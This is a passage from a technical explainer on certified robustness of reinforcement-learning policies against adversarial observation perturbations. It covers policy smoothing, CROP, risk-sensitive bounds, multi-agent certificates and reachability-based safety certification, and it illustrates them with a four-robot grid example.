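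The certified radius provides no such protection. Flipping a single input makes a change of length 1, about seven times the mean radius of 0.141, and changing one input by 0.20 also exceeds that radius. An attacker with a budget of 0.20 per input can shift all 75 inputs, which makes a change of length $0.2\sqrt{75}\approx1.73$, about twelve times the mean radius. Shifting only the 25 inputs of the obstacle layer by 0.20 still makes a change of length 1.

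The certificate also applies only to robots that vote over noisy copies. Ahmed found that voting lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65%, so the robots in the tests use the ordinary policy and have no certificate. Ahmed presents the radius only as a check on how smoothly the trained policy responds.

### From single actions to whole runs

Even robots that voted would need more than a certificate for each action. If every action in a normal run is certified against the attacker's budget, the run goes as it would without the attack. But if the attacker can change just one action, the robot may enter a part of the board where nobody has computed a certificate.

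Four robots take 256 actions in 64 steps. If each action had a 99% chance of being certified, independently of the others, all 256 would be certified in fewer than 8% of runs. The certificates are also statistical, so some may be wrong. If each has an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 256 is wrong could be as high as 25.6%.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by certifying the outcome of the run instead. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. The attacker has a total budget $B$ for the whole run,

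$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B,$$

and may spend it whenever it likes, using everything that has happened so far. If the agent reaches some goal with probability $p$ without an attack, with the noise included, then under any such attack it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big).$$

The formula resembles the one for a single vote, but the proof is harder because later perturbations can depend on earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow a simple shifted distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound holds against every attacker, even one that adapts at every step. The result holds even when the agent sees only part of the state and the attacker knows all of it, so it covers robots with local views.

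The guarantee is weak against an attack like Ahmed's. If all four robots reach their goals in 95% of runs despite noise with $\sigma=0.1$, a total change of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed success rate to 74%, and 0.2 lowers it to 36%. Changing one input of one robot by 0.2 at a single step is enough to reach the second total. Shifting every input of every robot by 0.20 for 64 steps brings the total to about 27.7, which leaves practically no guarantee. More noise would raise the limit, but it would also obscure the map.

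Kumar and colleagues showed that the bound is tight, meaning that some policy in some game loses exactly this much, so a better guarantee has to use facts about the particular game. They tested the method on Cartpole, a car on a hill, 250 steps of Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed average for the protected agent was higher than the score of an ordinary agent under a practical attack. The guarantees were weak for a full game of Pong. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the protected agents, the agents lost much less than the guarantee allowed. It isn't clear whether the guarantee was too cautious or the attack too weak.

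*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both single actions and the reward of a run. One of its methods searches the actions an attacker could cause for the lowest resulting reward, which gave tighter bounds than smoothing the whole run.

Newer work certifies something other than the average. An average can hide a few disastrous runs, so Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, derived lower bounds on

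$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\approx\mathbb E[X]+\frac\beta2\,\mathrm{Var}[X],$$

where $X$ is the total reward and a negative $\beta$ penalises variation. With $\beta=-0.1$, a policy that averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 10 rates about 95, and one with a standard deviation of 20 rates about 80. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, especially for large budgets, but too much caution lowered it again. Their model assumes that the agent would see the full state without an attack.

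A certificate for random noise is much easier to obtain. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs a policy 10,000 times and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. One PPO agent broke its safety limit in 10.6% of runs without noise, and the certified upper bound was 11.3%. At the highest level of state noise, 31.8% of runs failed, and the bound was 32.9%. These bounds are tight because the noise follows a known distribution, but they don't cover an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation.

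### Certificates for teams

In a team, the attacker can look for the member whose action is easiest to change. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start from the smallest radius among the agents. If $d_i$ is the certified radius of agent $i$, the joint action stays the same for any change to each agent's observation up to

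$$D=\min(d_1,\dots,d_n).$$

A single agent whose top action wins only narrowly can make $D$ very small, even if its action hardly matters. Mu and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much each agent's action contributes to the team's reward. They test whether each agent's most-voted action wins more than half the votes, and multiply the resulting p-value by the agent's estimated contribution. Agents that contribute little therefore pass the test more easily, and agents that fail are left out of the minimum.

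This enlarges the radius but weakens the guarantee. The radius no longer covers agents that dropped out, and an agent with low importance can pass the test with weak evidence. Importance is also measured in units of reward, so doubling all rewards would double the adjusted p-values without changing the evidence. The correction for multiple tests controls the expected share of false certificates, which is weaker than guaranteeing that there are none.

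For the reward of a whole run, Mu and colleagues search a tree of possible runs. When an agent's favourite action fails the test, the search also follows its second choice. The lowest reward at the end of any branch becomes the team's lower bound, and the smallest radius along the way becomes the permitted perturbation. The table gives results at a noise level of 0.1 for two small grid games:

| Team | Agents | Certified radius | Guaranteed reward | Reward under PGD |
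|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 2 | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 2 | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch | 4 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 4 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The guarantees are close to what the teams earned under attack, but the radii are small. The table shows the same tradeoff as the smoothed robots, since QMIX had the larger radius in both games and much less reward. The search needs a simulator that can continue from any state, so whoever computes the certificate must see more than the agents do. The search can also grow very quickly. If each of four robots had two possible actions at every step, there would be 16 branches per step and about $10^{77}$ possible runs of 64 steps.

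### Certifying safety when only training reveals the state

A designer may care less about reward than about whether a robot crashes. A crash depends on the true state, which the robot doesn't see. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, assume that the true state is available during training, as it is in a simulator. They split the policy into two networks. The first, $g$, learns to predict the state from the observation, and the second, $\pi_s$, chooses an action from the prediction:

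$$\pi(o)=\pi_s\big(g(o)\big).$$

The certificate is the largest budget, among a list of increasing values, for which the method can prove that no attack leads to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. For each budget, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a known state and follow the run that would occur without an attack.
2. At each step, calculate a range that contains every state that $g$ could predict from an observation within the budget.
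3. Calculate which actions $\pi_s$ could choose for predictions in that range.
4. Simulate each of these actions from the true state, and repeat the calculation for the states they lead to.
5. If any branch reaches an unsafe state, stop and return the previous budget. If none does, try the next one.

The result is sound as long as step 3 never misses an action the attacker could cause. Including impossible actions only makes the certificate more cautious. Unlike a certificate for a single action, this one can hold even when the attacker changes the car's actions, provided every resulting path stays safe. It also holds for an attacker who sees the whole state, because the calculation covers every perturbation within the budget.

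Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in three traffic scenarios. The car received an image, from which $g$ predicted the positions of the two nearest vehicles, and the car's own position was known. A state was unsafe if the car collided or came within one unit of another vehicle. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training led to useful certificates. Adversarial training that also taught $g$ to predict the true state from attacked images gave the best balance of reward and certified safety.

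Wu and colleagues limited the search to 500 nodes and ran it over 5, 10 or 15 steps. At 10 steps, it examined less than 0.01% of the full tree, but the limit guarantees this because five actions per step produce a tree of about 12 million nodes. They also report that the search rarely reached the limit, which is better evidence of its efficiency.

The four robots would be a harder case. POGEMA's rules already prevent collisions, so a certificate would have to show that every robot reaches its goal by step 64. That horizon is more than four times the longest one tested, and four robots with five moves each have 625 joint actions per step. Each certificate also holds for only one starting state and assumes that the simulator predicts the other vehicles correctly. Designers can use the method to check a policy before deployment, but a robot can't use it during a run to decide whether to trust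 its current window, because the search has to start from the true state.
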